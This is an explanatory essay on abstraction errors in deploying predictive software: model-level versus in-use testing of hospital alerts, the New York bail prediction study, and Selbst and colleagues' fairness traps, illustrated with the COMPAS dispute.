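# Abstraction errors in deploying AI systems: treating a human process as a purely technical one

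## Two ways to describe a deployed AI system

Courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices use software to estimate unknown facts about people, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date or whether a patient will get worse overnight. A judge, nurse or caseworker then usually decides what to do. Before anyone can test such software, they have to describe it, and every description leaves something out. An *abstraction error*, as Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) called it in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, means attributing to the software a property, such as fairness or safety, that only the larger system of people and tools can have. The mistake matters because people choose what to test based on how they describe the software. Hospital staff who think of an alert as a tool for detecting illness will check how much illness it detects, and may never find out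 whether patients do any better.

### Abstraction in programming

Programmers value abstraction, which means describing a piece of software by what goes in and what comes out, and ignoring the rest. The textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* uses squaring as its example. In the SICP Comparison Edition's *Procedures Functions as Black-Box Abstractions*, one function multiplies a number by itself, while another takes the number's logarithm, doubles it and converts the result back into an ordinary number. Both give the same answer for any positive number, so a programmer who needs a square can treat either as a "black box" and use it without looking inside. Large programs would be nearly impossible to write without black boxes, since nobody can keep the workings of every part in mind at once.

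Machine learning, which fits software to past data, inherited the habit. A developer feeds in the records of past patients, the software returns a score for each, and the developer checks the scores against what happened. Selbst and colleagues point out that almost all researchers working on fair machine learning up to 2019 drew the same boundary around the model, its inputs and its outputs. That boundary excludes the people who will read the scores and what they do in response.

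Squaring can be fully described by its inputs and outputs, because seven squared is 49 regardless of who asks or what they do with the answer. A warning about a patient, however, is useful only if somebody acts on it and the action helps.

Researchers who study technology in its social setting use the term *sociotechnical system* for people, rules, organisations and machines that together produce a result. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone, which can't make a call without a network, a company to run the network and somebody at the other end, even though it looks self-contained. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), voluntary guidance that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical" and attributes their risks and benefits partly to who operates them and in what setting. Hardly anyone would deny this, but people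 disagree about how much of the sociotechnical system a test has to include.

### One hospital alert, from data to outcome

Take a tool that watches for *clinical deterioration*, which *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* defines as a patient's passage into a worse state of health, with a greater risk of further harm and death. Hospitals call such tools early warning scores. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, give each step between the data and the patient's fate a letter:

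| Letter | Step | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| X | Data about the person | Age, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results |
| R | Risk score | The tool's estimate, say 0.35, of the chance that the patient will deteriorate |
| Ŷ ("Y-hat") | Assessment | The label "high risk", which pages a nurse |
| D | Decision | The nurse examines the patient, calls a doctor or carries on as before |
| Y | Outcome | The patient deteriorates or does not |
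| Z | Policy | Whether the alert is on, and the hospital's rules for responding to it |

The score R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X) is the probability of deterioration (Y = 1) among patients whose data look like X. Somebody has to pick a cut-off t to turn the score into a label: Ŷ = 1 if R(X) > t, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise. With a cut-off of 0.3, a patient who scores 0.31 sets off the alert and a patient who scores 0.29 does not, though their risks are nearly the same. The choice of cut-off may depend on factors outside the software. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, an earlier and longer version of the same argument, note that it may come from a limit on resources, such as how many patients the night staff can see, or from weighing missed cases against false alarms.

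The software's part ends at D. Raji and colleagues argue that a prediction tool can change outcomes only by changing decisions. For example, telling a nurse that a patient's risk is 80% can help the patient only if it changes what the nurse decides to do.

Z is the easiest variable to overlook because it is usually set for the whole hospital rather than for each patient. It covers whether the alert is installed and what guidance comes with it, such as whether a high score is reason enough to order tests. In its simplest form, Z = 1 when the alert is on and Z = 0 when it is off. Some evidence suggests that the guidance matters a good deal. According to *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis*, early warning tools have often failed to improve outcomes in use. One that succeeded, the Advanced Alert Monitor, combined its predictions with a dedicated surveillance team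 and a fixed follow-up procedure. This single success cannot prove that the team made the difference, since the model was different too, but it is what one would expect if the response matters as much as the score.

### The alert as automation and as an intervention

One way to describe the alert is as *automation*: a machine spots patients in trouble, a task a nurse would otherwise do. The natural test is to run the software on past patients' records and count how often it is right. This *model-level test* needs only X, R, Ŷ and Y. Developers can repeat it easily, and buyers can use it to compare rival tools on the same data.

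The results usually come as a few standard numbers. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of patients the tool flags among those who deteriorate. *Precision* is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

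Lowering an alert's cut-off catches more sick patients but also sets off more false alarms, so precision tends to fall as sensitivity rises. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* compares a new alert with NEWS2, a conventional early warning score, in a working hospital. NEWS2 caught a larger share of the deteriorating patients, but only 16% of its alerts were right, against 60% for the new model's red alerts. Which is better depends on how much harm results from missing a patient and how many alarms the staff can handle. The AUC doesn't depend on a choice of cut-off, so it can't show how well a given cut-off will work in a hospital. For example, Epic's sepsis alert had a reported AUC above 0.80 but missed 67% of sepsis patients in an outside check, as Raji and colleagues recount.

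The other description treats the alert as an *intervention*, a change to a process that was already running. Before the hospital bought any software, nurses already checked on their patients and doctors already had suspicions about them. The quantity to measure is therefore the average of Y with the alert on (Z = 1) minus the average of Y with it off (Z = 0). Liu and colleagues use a term from earlier work, "bureaucratic counterfactual", for the process that would have continued without the tool. A *test in use* compares decisions or outcomes with and without the tool in a working setting.

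Nobody can observe the same patient on the same night both with the alert and without it. Researchers usually get around this with a *randomised trial*, in which chance decides who gets the new procedure, so that the groups otherwise differ only by luck. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the large MASAI trial, which assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme either to standard reading of their scans by two readers or to reading with AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here measures the readers and the software together, but the same statistic can also describe a program alone, depending on what the tester includes. The trial did not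 measure deaths from breast cancer, the outcome that patients care about most.

People also react to a tool in ways that records of past patients don't show. *Automation bias* is a person's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a formal definition that includes both doing the wrong thing because the machine recommended it and missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Sánchez reports that the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, though this evidence comes from smaller or non-randomised studies. Staff can also make the opposite error and stop responding to an alarm that is usually false, which clinicians call alert fatigue.

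### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate. The tool flags 180 patients, including 80 of those 100.

A model-level test reports that the tool found 80 of the 100, a sensitivity of 80%. Its precision is 80 out of 180, or about 44%. That looks like a respectable tool. (Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, comes to 88%. A tool that never flagged anybody would score 90%, which is why plain accuracy is a poor guide when the thing to predict is uncommon.)

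Staff on the ward act on half of the 80 correct alerts. Of those 40 patients, 30 were already getting treatment because a nurse or doctor had noticed that something was wrong, so the alert changes the care of only 10. Treatment helps one in five, so 2 patients are better off. The 100 false alerts also take up staff time. Tested in use, the system helps 2 patients in 1,000, or one for every 90 alerts.

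Both tests are correct. They measure different stretches of the same chain, and the whole calculation fits on one line:

100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 2

In order, the factors are the number of patients who will deteriorate, the share of them whom the tool flags, the share of correct alerts that staff act on, the share of those patients who were not already getting treatment, and the share whom treatment helps. Only the second factor, 0.8, is a sensitivity. If the developers raised it to 1, so that the tool missed nobody, the hospital would help 2.5 patients instead of 2. With sensitivity still at 0.8, the hospital would help 4 if staff acted on every correct alert. It would also help 4 if half of the patients whose alerts staff acted on, instead of a quarter, were not already getting treatment, but a test of sensitivity would not measure that improvement.

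The multiplication treats the factors as independent, but they affect one another. Raji and colleagues suggest that a tool which flags too many people may make staff less willing to respond. If so, cutting the false alerts might raise the share of true ones that staff act on, and better software would help more than the calculation above implies. But the tool also misses 20 patients. If nurses came to rely on the alert and overlooked just two of those 20 whom they would once have caught and helped, the whole gain would be lost. The hospital cannot tell from past records alone which of these will happen.

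The test in use is difficult to run when the effect is small. A randomised trial would need several hundred thousand patients to reliably detect an effect of 2 patients in 1,000 against a background rate of roughly one in ten. A model-level test needs only records that the hospital already has, which is a reason not to dismiss the automation description as naive.

Researchers hold four main views on this choice. Some would build and test a predictor on its own. Others hold that fairness is a property of the institution and not of the model. A third group treats a prediction tool as a change of policy, and a fourth traces accidents to the whole organisation. The evidence bears on five disagreements between these views: what people do with risk scores, whether accurate predictions lead to better outcomes, whether removing people from the process removes the error, whether language models' test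 scores predict their performance in use, and who chooses what to measure.

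## The case for building and testing a predictor on its own

A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. A commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella on a cloudy morning needs only a forecast, because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) uses these examples to argue that economists, who mostly study cause and effect, have neglected a large class of decisions like the commuter's. For such decisions, it makes sense to build the most accurate predictor possible and test its accuracy.

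### Decisions that need only a forecast

The argument rests on a short piece of calculus. D and Y again stand for the decision and the outcome, and π is the payoff, meaning how good the result is given both. A change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂D)

The term ∂π/∂D is the direct effect of the decision, with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella is valuable if it rains and a nuisance if it doesn't, so this term depends on Y, and somebody has to predict Y. The product after the plus sign is the decision's effect through the outcome, and learning ∂Y/∂D requires studying cause and effect. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, so ∂Y/∂D is zero and the product disappears, whereas a rain dance has no direct effect and its value depends entirely on ∂Y/∂D.

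Once the commuter has a forecast, simple arithmetic can settle whether to carry an umbrella. If carrying it causes 1 unit of annoyance and a soaking causes 5, the umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. The commuter doesn't need to know why it rains, so machine learning suits this kind of decision. Developers tune its models for accurate predictions, and the models give few guarantees about the influence of any single factor.

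Hip and knee replacements are the paper's real example. An operation costs about $15,000 and months of painful recovery, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues took the records of 98,090 patients of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, and predicted who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. Overall, 4.2% did. Among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% did. (That is the figure in the paper's table. The text gives 56%, which doesn't fit its own statement that this group accounts for a tenth of the futile operations.)

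They then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to eligible patients of middling risk. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people more likely to live long enough to benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have survived the year. A predictor can estimate these effects, but someone still has to decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

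### The New York bail study

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (working paper 2017, journal version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues chose bail because it is so close to an umbrella decision. A defendant in jail can't skip a court date, so nobody needs to study whether jail prevents that, and the judge only has to predict who would skip if released.

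The data cover 758,027 defendants who faced a release decision in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers set aside 203,338 of these cases for a final check and worked with the rest. Their software used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. The paper calls failure to appear "crime" for convenience, so its headline figures about crime in New York measure missed court dates.

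The predictor had an AUC of 0.707, which is moderate. Kleinberg and colleagues say that this number cannot show whether the software would improve decisions. If judges already ranked defendants perfectly, even an excellent predictor would add nothing, and if they released people at random, a weak one would help. The researchers therefore compared the judges' decisions with a simulated release rule, which works as follows:

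1. Train the predictor on 40% of the working cases.
2. Score every defendant in a separate 20%, and sort them from lowest risk to highest.
3. Release defendants from the low end of the list until the release rate reaches a chosen level.
4. Count the missed court dates. For defendants whom the judges had released, use what actually happened. For defendants whom the judges had jailed, use an estimate from similar people whom judges released, drawn from the remaining 40% of cases.

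Scaled to 1,000 defendants, the results come to roughly this:

| | Jailed | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 264 | 113 |
| Simulated rule, same number jailed | 264 | 85 |
| Simulated rule, same number missing court | 154 | 113 |

The rule could cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by about 42% without more missed dates. The researchers repeated the exercise on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties across the country, counting re-arrests as well as missed dates. The gains were smaller but still large, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

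### Outcomes that nobody observed

Step 4 is the weak point, because when a judge jails a defendant, nobody can find out whether that defendant would have come back to court. This problem is called *selective labels*, and it occurs when people's past decisions determine which outcomes get into the data. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) points out that the cases with known outcomes are then not a random sample of the population.

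Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of gang tattoos. Suppose judges can see these tattoos, the records don't mention them, and judges never release a young defendant who has one. The released young defendants in the data would then all be people without gang tattoos. A rule built on those records would underestimate the risk of young defendants who have them and release them.

Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the researchers knew how everyone released had behaved. In their main analysis, they started with that released group and calculated what would have happened if the court had also jailed some of them, in order of predicted risk. This way, they didn't have to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved.

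Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the next most lenient fifth jailed an extra 6.6% of all defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing by predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an extra 2.8%, or twice the reduction with the same 6.6%. This comparison could mislead if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting signs of risk that aren't in the records. To check, the researchers trained a model only on people whom the lenient judges had released. The model also predicted the behaviour of people whom stricter judges released, which it shouldn't have done if the lenient judges had this skill.

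The full rule in the table also releases people whom judges had jailed, so estimating its effects requires some guessing about whether those people would have missed court. To see how much this mattered, the researchers assumed the worst case, in which everyone the lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The rule kept 58% of its reduction in missed dates (roughly 14% instead of 25%) and 44% of its reduction in jailing (roughly 19% instead of 42%). It seems fairly secure that there is some gain, but its size is much less certain, and the estimated cut in jailing depends more on the unobserved outcomes than the cut in missed dates does.

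### Judges' other aims

A rule can also look better than a judge because it is designed for only one of the judge's goals. The researchers call this *omitted payoff bias*. For example, judges might have been trying to prevent violence, whatever the law said. But the rule trained on missed court dates would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%, with the same number of people in jail.

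Race was another concern. The software had no access to it, but other facts about a defendant can stand in for it. Minority defendants made up 88.9% of the people the judges jailed and would have made up 90.1% under the software's rule. The researchers then ranked defendants separately within each group and stopped jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once the number jailed from each group matched the judges' number. This removed the increase and led to almost no more missed court dates than the original rule.

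Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on jobs or families, which a judge might also want to protect. They relied instead on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which half of 16 judges received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the guidelines. That inference seems to me too hasty to rely on heavily, since a judge might follow official guidelines simply because doing so is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

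### Formulas against experts

To find out why a formula with a few dozen facts would do better than a judge who can see the defendant, the researchers built another model, which predicted what judges would decide and used no information about how defendants behaved. Jailing people in the order given by this model worked better than the judges' actual decisions and achieved about half of the gain from ranking by risk. The model captures judges' usual habits but not what makes them depart from those habits in a particular case, such as a defendant's manner in court, and those departures made decisions worse on average.

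Psychologists had been reporting similar results for decades. In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book comparing predictions made by an expert's informal judgement with predictions made by a fixed formula from the same facts about a person. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed 136 studies and found that the formula almost always did as well as the expert or better. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the expert was more accurate in at most 5% of the studies.

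*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a statistical summary of studies on health and behaviour, found that formulas were only about 10% more accurate than human judgement on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in many of the rest the two performed similarly. Even when they perform equally well, the formula is preferable if it is cheaper and gives the same answer every time.

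Kleinberg and colleagues complain, however, that the older comparisons largely ignored selective labels. A study of hiring, for instance, might look only at people whom the employer had hired. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) also describes the problem as often overlooked. The older studies also tended to score experts on a single outcome when the experts may have cared about several. These studies are strong evidence that formulas are good at combining recorded facts, but weaker evidence that replacing the expert would make people better off.

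### Reuse, comparison and repair

Drawing a narrow boundary around the predictor also lets developers treat it as a black box. They can reuse it elsewhere, compare it with alternatives, or repair it without rebuilding the whole system.

Reuse matters because many courts and agencies lack the data and staff to build their own tools. Liu and colleagues, who criticise designing for prediction alone, cite an argument by Ludwig and others that the return on public money spent on such tools can be infinite, partly because the tools are portable. Economists call a return infinite when a programme benefits people and pays for itself. But a predictor is less portable than a squaring function, because its developers fitted it to a particular population. Liu and colleagues warn that performance can vary widely even between places that look alike, so a buyer can't rely on the vendor's figures. The buyer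 can at least test the tool on local records before using it.

Testing a predictor on its own is most useful for comparing models. The bail researchers ran their software and a much simpler statistical method, logistic regression, on the same cases. The software's gain was 25% larger, so logistic regression would have delivered about four-fifths as much. They learned this without putting any defendant at risk. Testing each candidate model separately in the courts would take years.

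The racial limit in the bail study is a good example of a repair, because the researchers changed the rule for using the scores and left the predictor alone. They could also change the predictor's target. When they trained it on murder, rape and robbery instead of missed court dates, the simulated reduction in those crimes rose from 13.3% to 57.3%. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, do something similar in theory, modelling what the policymaker wants for society separately from what the software's designer wants.

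### When a good forecast is enough

Critics such as Raji and colleagues accept the umbrella example and agree that prediction is enough when decision-makers already know how their decision will change the outcome. The two sides disagree about how many real decisions are like that.

A prediction is enough to decide bail if the only choice is between jail and release and the only concern is missed court dates. It is less likely to be enough once a judge can also order supervision or offer support services, because someone then has to find out how well those work, and for whom. Kleinberg and colleagues note that jail can also raise a defendant's chance of conviction and reduce later employment. Keeping the number of people in jail constant avoids having to weigh this harm, but only if jail is about as bad for the people the rule would jail as for those judges jail now.

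The researchers say that their argument doesn't carry over to sentencing. A sentencing judge may care about retribution, deterrence and remorse, so better predictions of reoffending wouldn't show that the sentences were better. The argument also fails for the hospital alert, because a nurse who knows that a patient is likely to deteriorate may still not know whether treatment will help, and the patients at highest risk are not necessarily the ones who would benefit most.

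The decision also has to follow the score. The researchers assumed in the bail simulation that judges would comply fully. They say that they can't tell from their data how judges would respond, and that only experimental pilots could measure the real effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) note in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that people frequently override such recommendations. Bad overrides would shrink the gains, though judges could also increase them by catching the rule's mistakes.

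So the 25% and 42% figures compare real judges with a rule that no court was using, not judges with and without a prediction tool. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use the software as an aid and did not propose letting it make the decisions. New York's judges already had an aid, a six-item checklist that produced a release recommendation, and they appeared to give it only modest weight.

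## The case that fairness belongs to the institution, not the model

In the New York bail simulation, the researchers kept the number of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail at the judges' level, which was possible because nobody in a simulation overrides the rule. In a working court, a judge reads the score and then decides, so nobody who looks only at the software can promise how many people from each group will go to jail. Selbst and colleagues based their 2019 argument on this difference. They treat an abstraction error as a kind of category error because it attributes fairness to software, when only the system around the software, such as a criminal justice system or a labour market, can be fair.

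Selbst and colleagues include some of their own work in the criticism. Two of the five authors, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had helped develop a method for removing bias from training data, and the 2019 paper gives that method as an example of a boundary drawn too tightly. They say that most papers in the field are excellent on their own terms, and that they object to the approach the papers share.

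The complaint is older than the current wave of machine learning and comes from science and technology studies, a field whose researchers observe how people make and use technology. Selbst and colleagues name four writers who criticised an earlier generation of AI along similar lines: Lucy Suchman in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Harry Collins in *Artificial Experts* (1990), Phil Agre in a 1997 essay on trying to reform AI, and Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied AI researchers. According to Selbst and colleagues, these writers found that the habits of computer science worked against the social goals AI researchers had set themselves.

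### Three places to draw the boundary

A *frame* is the boundary that testers draw around what they model and measure. Selbst and colleagues describe three, each wider than the one before. For a tool that predicts missed court dates, they come to this:

| Frame | Inside the boundary | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The model that links records to labels such as "missed court" | Whether it predicts well for people whose records it has not seen |
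| Data | The model, the records and the labels | Whether the records are skewed, or whether errors fall more often on one group |
| Sociotechnical | All of these, plus the judge, the court and its rules | Whether the court treats defendants fairly |

Selbst and colleagues argue that nobody can define fairness in the algorithmic frame, because the only aim there is to reproduce the link between records and labels. Most research on fair machine learning uses the data frame, in which a researcher can question the records or require a model to treat groups alike by some formula. Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that follow from leaving out people and institutions.

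### A judge outside the frame

Researchers fall into the *framing trap* when they fail to model the whole system in which they want fairness to hold. At a first hearing, a court can release a defendant, set bail or order detention. People judge the court by those decisions, but a risk assessment tool produces only a score. A vendor might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if the court uses the recommended cut-offs, but judges don't follow recommendations consistently.

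A hypothetical example shows how the guarantee fails. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, A and B. An auditor who checks the tool finds no disparity. The judge then follows every detention recommendation for group A but overrides half of them for group B, so the court detains 20 of every 100 defendants in group A but only 10 of every 100 in group B. The table includes two other courts.

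| | Tool recommends detaining, per 100 | Judge overrides | Court detains, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court 1 | A 20, B 20 | None in A, half in B | A 20, B 10 |
| Court 2 | A 20, B 20 | Half in A, half in B | A 10, B 10 |
| Court 3 | A 20, B 10 | Half in A, none in B | A 10, B 10 |

In court 2, the judge ignores the tool equally often for both groups, so the court still detains equal numbers. Uneven overrides can make the numbers unequal, as in court 1. They can also make them equal, as in court 3, where the tool would fail an audit. Equal numbers are only one idea of fairness, though. If the judge in court 1 had good reasons to release those ten people, detaining 20 people from one group and 10 from the other might be right. Real judges do override unevenly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Albright found that judges departed from bail recommendations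 more often for Black defendants, imposing cash bail that the recommendation didn't include.

As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues borrow *heterogeneous engineering* from the sociologist John Law, who used the idea in a study of Portuguese expansion. It means planning for what people will do and what machines will do at the same time. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes aerospace as an industry that already works this way, since nobody can develop flight technology without knowing flight-deck procedures and air traffic control.

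*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) uses the concept of the framing trap to challenge a common assumption in the field that designers must trade fairness against accuracy.

### Software moved to a new setting

The last section listed reuse as a benefit of a narrow boundary. Selbst and colleagues call it the *portability trap*, because a tool made for one social setting can mislead or do harm in another. Programmers learn early to admire code that works anywhere. In machine learning they sort problems by the type of calculation, so predicting a loan default, a new arrest and a bad hire all count as "classification", and they use the same software for all three.

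They illustrate this trap with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that French engineers developed for West Africa. The equipment failed there because its designers had worked to different standards for electrical connections and hadn't considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Akrich calls such built-in expectations about the user a *script*.

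Fairness software also has assumptions built into it. A programmer writing a fairness method might assume that the records are close to the truth, so a difference between groups in the data is real, or that the groups are basically alike for the task, so the difference shows a fault in the data. Each assumption suits some places and not others, and a programmer who builds one into a reusable module makes that choice for every later user.

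A careful buyer would test the software on local records, but this catches only some of the differences between courts. Two counties could have identical statistics but respond differently to a missed court date. One might call the person and set a new appointment, while the other might issue an arrest warrant. The tool would be equally accurate in both, but wrongly predicting that someone will miss a date would mean different things to the two courts.

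### The COMPAS dispute

The *formalism trap* is the belief that a formula can capture the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness. Selbst and colleagues illustrate it with a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10.

Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 people, counting anyone with a score above 4 as flagged:

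| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because of the second and third rows, where Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high score. Northpointe, whose calculations were also correct, defended it with the last row, where flagged defendants were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

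Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool generally can't have both equally reliable flags and equal error rates across them. Suppose each group has 100 people, with 50 reoffenders in group A and 40 in group B. The tool catches 60% of reoffenders in both groups, which is 30 people in A and 24 in B. Suppose also that 60% of its flags are correct in each group. There are then two false flags for every three correct ones, so the tool wrongly flags 20 people in A and 16 in B. The false positive rate is 40% in A, where 50 people don't reoffend, and about 27% in B, where 60 don't.

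Her equation covers every such case. With p for the share who reoffend (the *base rate*), PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. A tool that correctly flags anyone can avoid this only by raising no false alarms. Moving the cut-off doesn't solve the problem either. Chouldechova found a large imbalance even at a cut-off of 7, which is higher than ProPublica's cut-off, the one some critics considered too low. A designer could equalize the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 24 people in group B instead of 16, but then a flag would be right 50% of the time in B and 60% in A. Jon Kleinberg and two co-authors proved a related result at about the same time.

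*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's data that had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it also changes the precision figures, but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its accusation.

### Choosing between definitions

Selbst and colleagues argue that the choice between the two definitions has to depend on the social setting, since mathematics can't settle it. When software screens job applications, a false positive means one extra interview for the employer, while a false negative ends a candidate's chances. In a criminal court, a false positive may keep somebody locked up, so equal false positive rates may matter most.

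The choice also depends on whose problem the tool is meant to solve. ProPublica observed, in reply to Northpointe's critique, that the company's customers were mainly judges and that things look very different from the defendants' side. A judge facing a defendant labeled high-risk wants to know how often that label is right, which is the tool's precision. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares more about the false positive rate, the chance of getting the label anyway.

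The sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker described similar disagreements over earlier technologies. When a technology is new, each *relevant social group* has its own idea of what it is for, and makers produce competing versions. Eventually one version wins and the argument stops, which they call *closure*. Closure can happen when someone redefines the problem to fit an existing solution. Selbst and colleagues fear that researchers will do this with fairness by agreeing that it means satisfying a formula, and will then declare success even though defendants are no better off.

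Those who place fairness in the institution also doubt that any formula can define it. US law lets an employer fire a worker for some reasons but not others, even though the worker loses the job either way. US regulators also have an "80% rule", under which it is a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another. Programmers have turned this rule into a measure of bias, but in law, failing it doesn't settle whether the employer discriminated. The employer may reply that the selection test is necessary for the job, and the worker may reply that an equally good and less discriminatory test exists. People also keep changing what counts as discrimination through elections and court cases, so programmers who fix one definition in code are taking a side in an ongoing dispute.

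This seems right about law, but it understates the formulas' value. Chouldechova found the conflict using only scores and labels, and without her proof Northpointe and ProPublica could have kept demanding a tool that satisfied them both. She also agreed that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and her paper shows how the two connect. If flagged people get the longest permitted sentence and everyone else gets the shortest, one group's average extra penalty relative to another is the difference in their flagging rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. With ProPublica's rates and sentences that differ by one year, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not have either. If the court instead offered flagged people help with staying out of trouble,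 the same flags would give the Black defendants more help.

### Changes in the court itself

A new tool can change the behavior and goals of the people around it, and designers who overlook this fall into the *ripple effect trap*. Before risk scores, a judge heard a probation officer's recommendation and formed an opinion about the defendant. Given a score, the judge might defer to it because it looks rigorous, or might resist a private company's influence over the court. Either reaction may fade or strengthen as scores become routine.

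A risk score can also shift the aims of sentencing. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven reasons for punishing people, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. The score bears mostly on one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets, and a judge who sees it at every sentencing may come to give that aim more weight.

Some side effects of new technology are common enough to expect. The sociologist Steve Barley studied two hospitals that had bought CT scanners, and found that radiologists and technicians used the new machines to continue an existing struggle over who could run the equipment and interpret its results. The computer scientist Rob Kling called this pattern *reinforcement politics*. People also adjust their behaviour to whatever is being measured. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire, with questions such as how many of the defendant's friends had been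 arrested, and defendants could easily guess which answers would look better. If its developers fitted the model to honest answers, dishonest ones would make its scores wrong. Even a tool that works as intended can be repurposed. A government elected on a promise to be tough on crime could take software that a court had adopted to release more people and use it to detain more.

Selbst and colleagues present these mostly as possibilities to look out for. Their paper doesn't measure how often a risk score shifts a judge's aims, or by how much, and they recommend pilot studies to find out.

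### Five questions, starting with whether to build

The *solutionism trap* is the failure to notice that the best answer may not involve technology. A designer who starts with a model and adds more and more of its surroundings may eventually describe the court well, but never asks whether the court needs a model. According to Selbst and colleagues, adding detail won't help when people are still fighting over what fairness means, or when the court is too complicated for anyone to model.

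They therefore advise taking the traps in reverse. Before building a tool, a designer should ask:

1. Is a technical solution appropriate here at all, given the setting and its politics? (solutionism)
2. Will the tool affect its surroundings predictably enough that the problem stays the same once it is in use? (ripple effect)
3. Can it handle what people mean by fairness, including fair procedure and the chance to dispute a result? (formalism)
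4. Does the model fit the place where people will use it? (portability)
5. Does the frame include the people who matter to fairness there, as well as the data? (framing)

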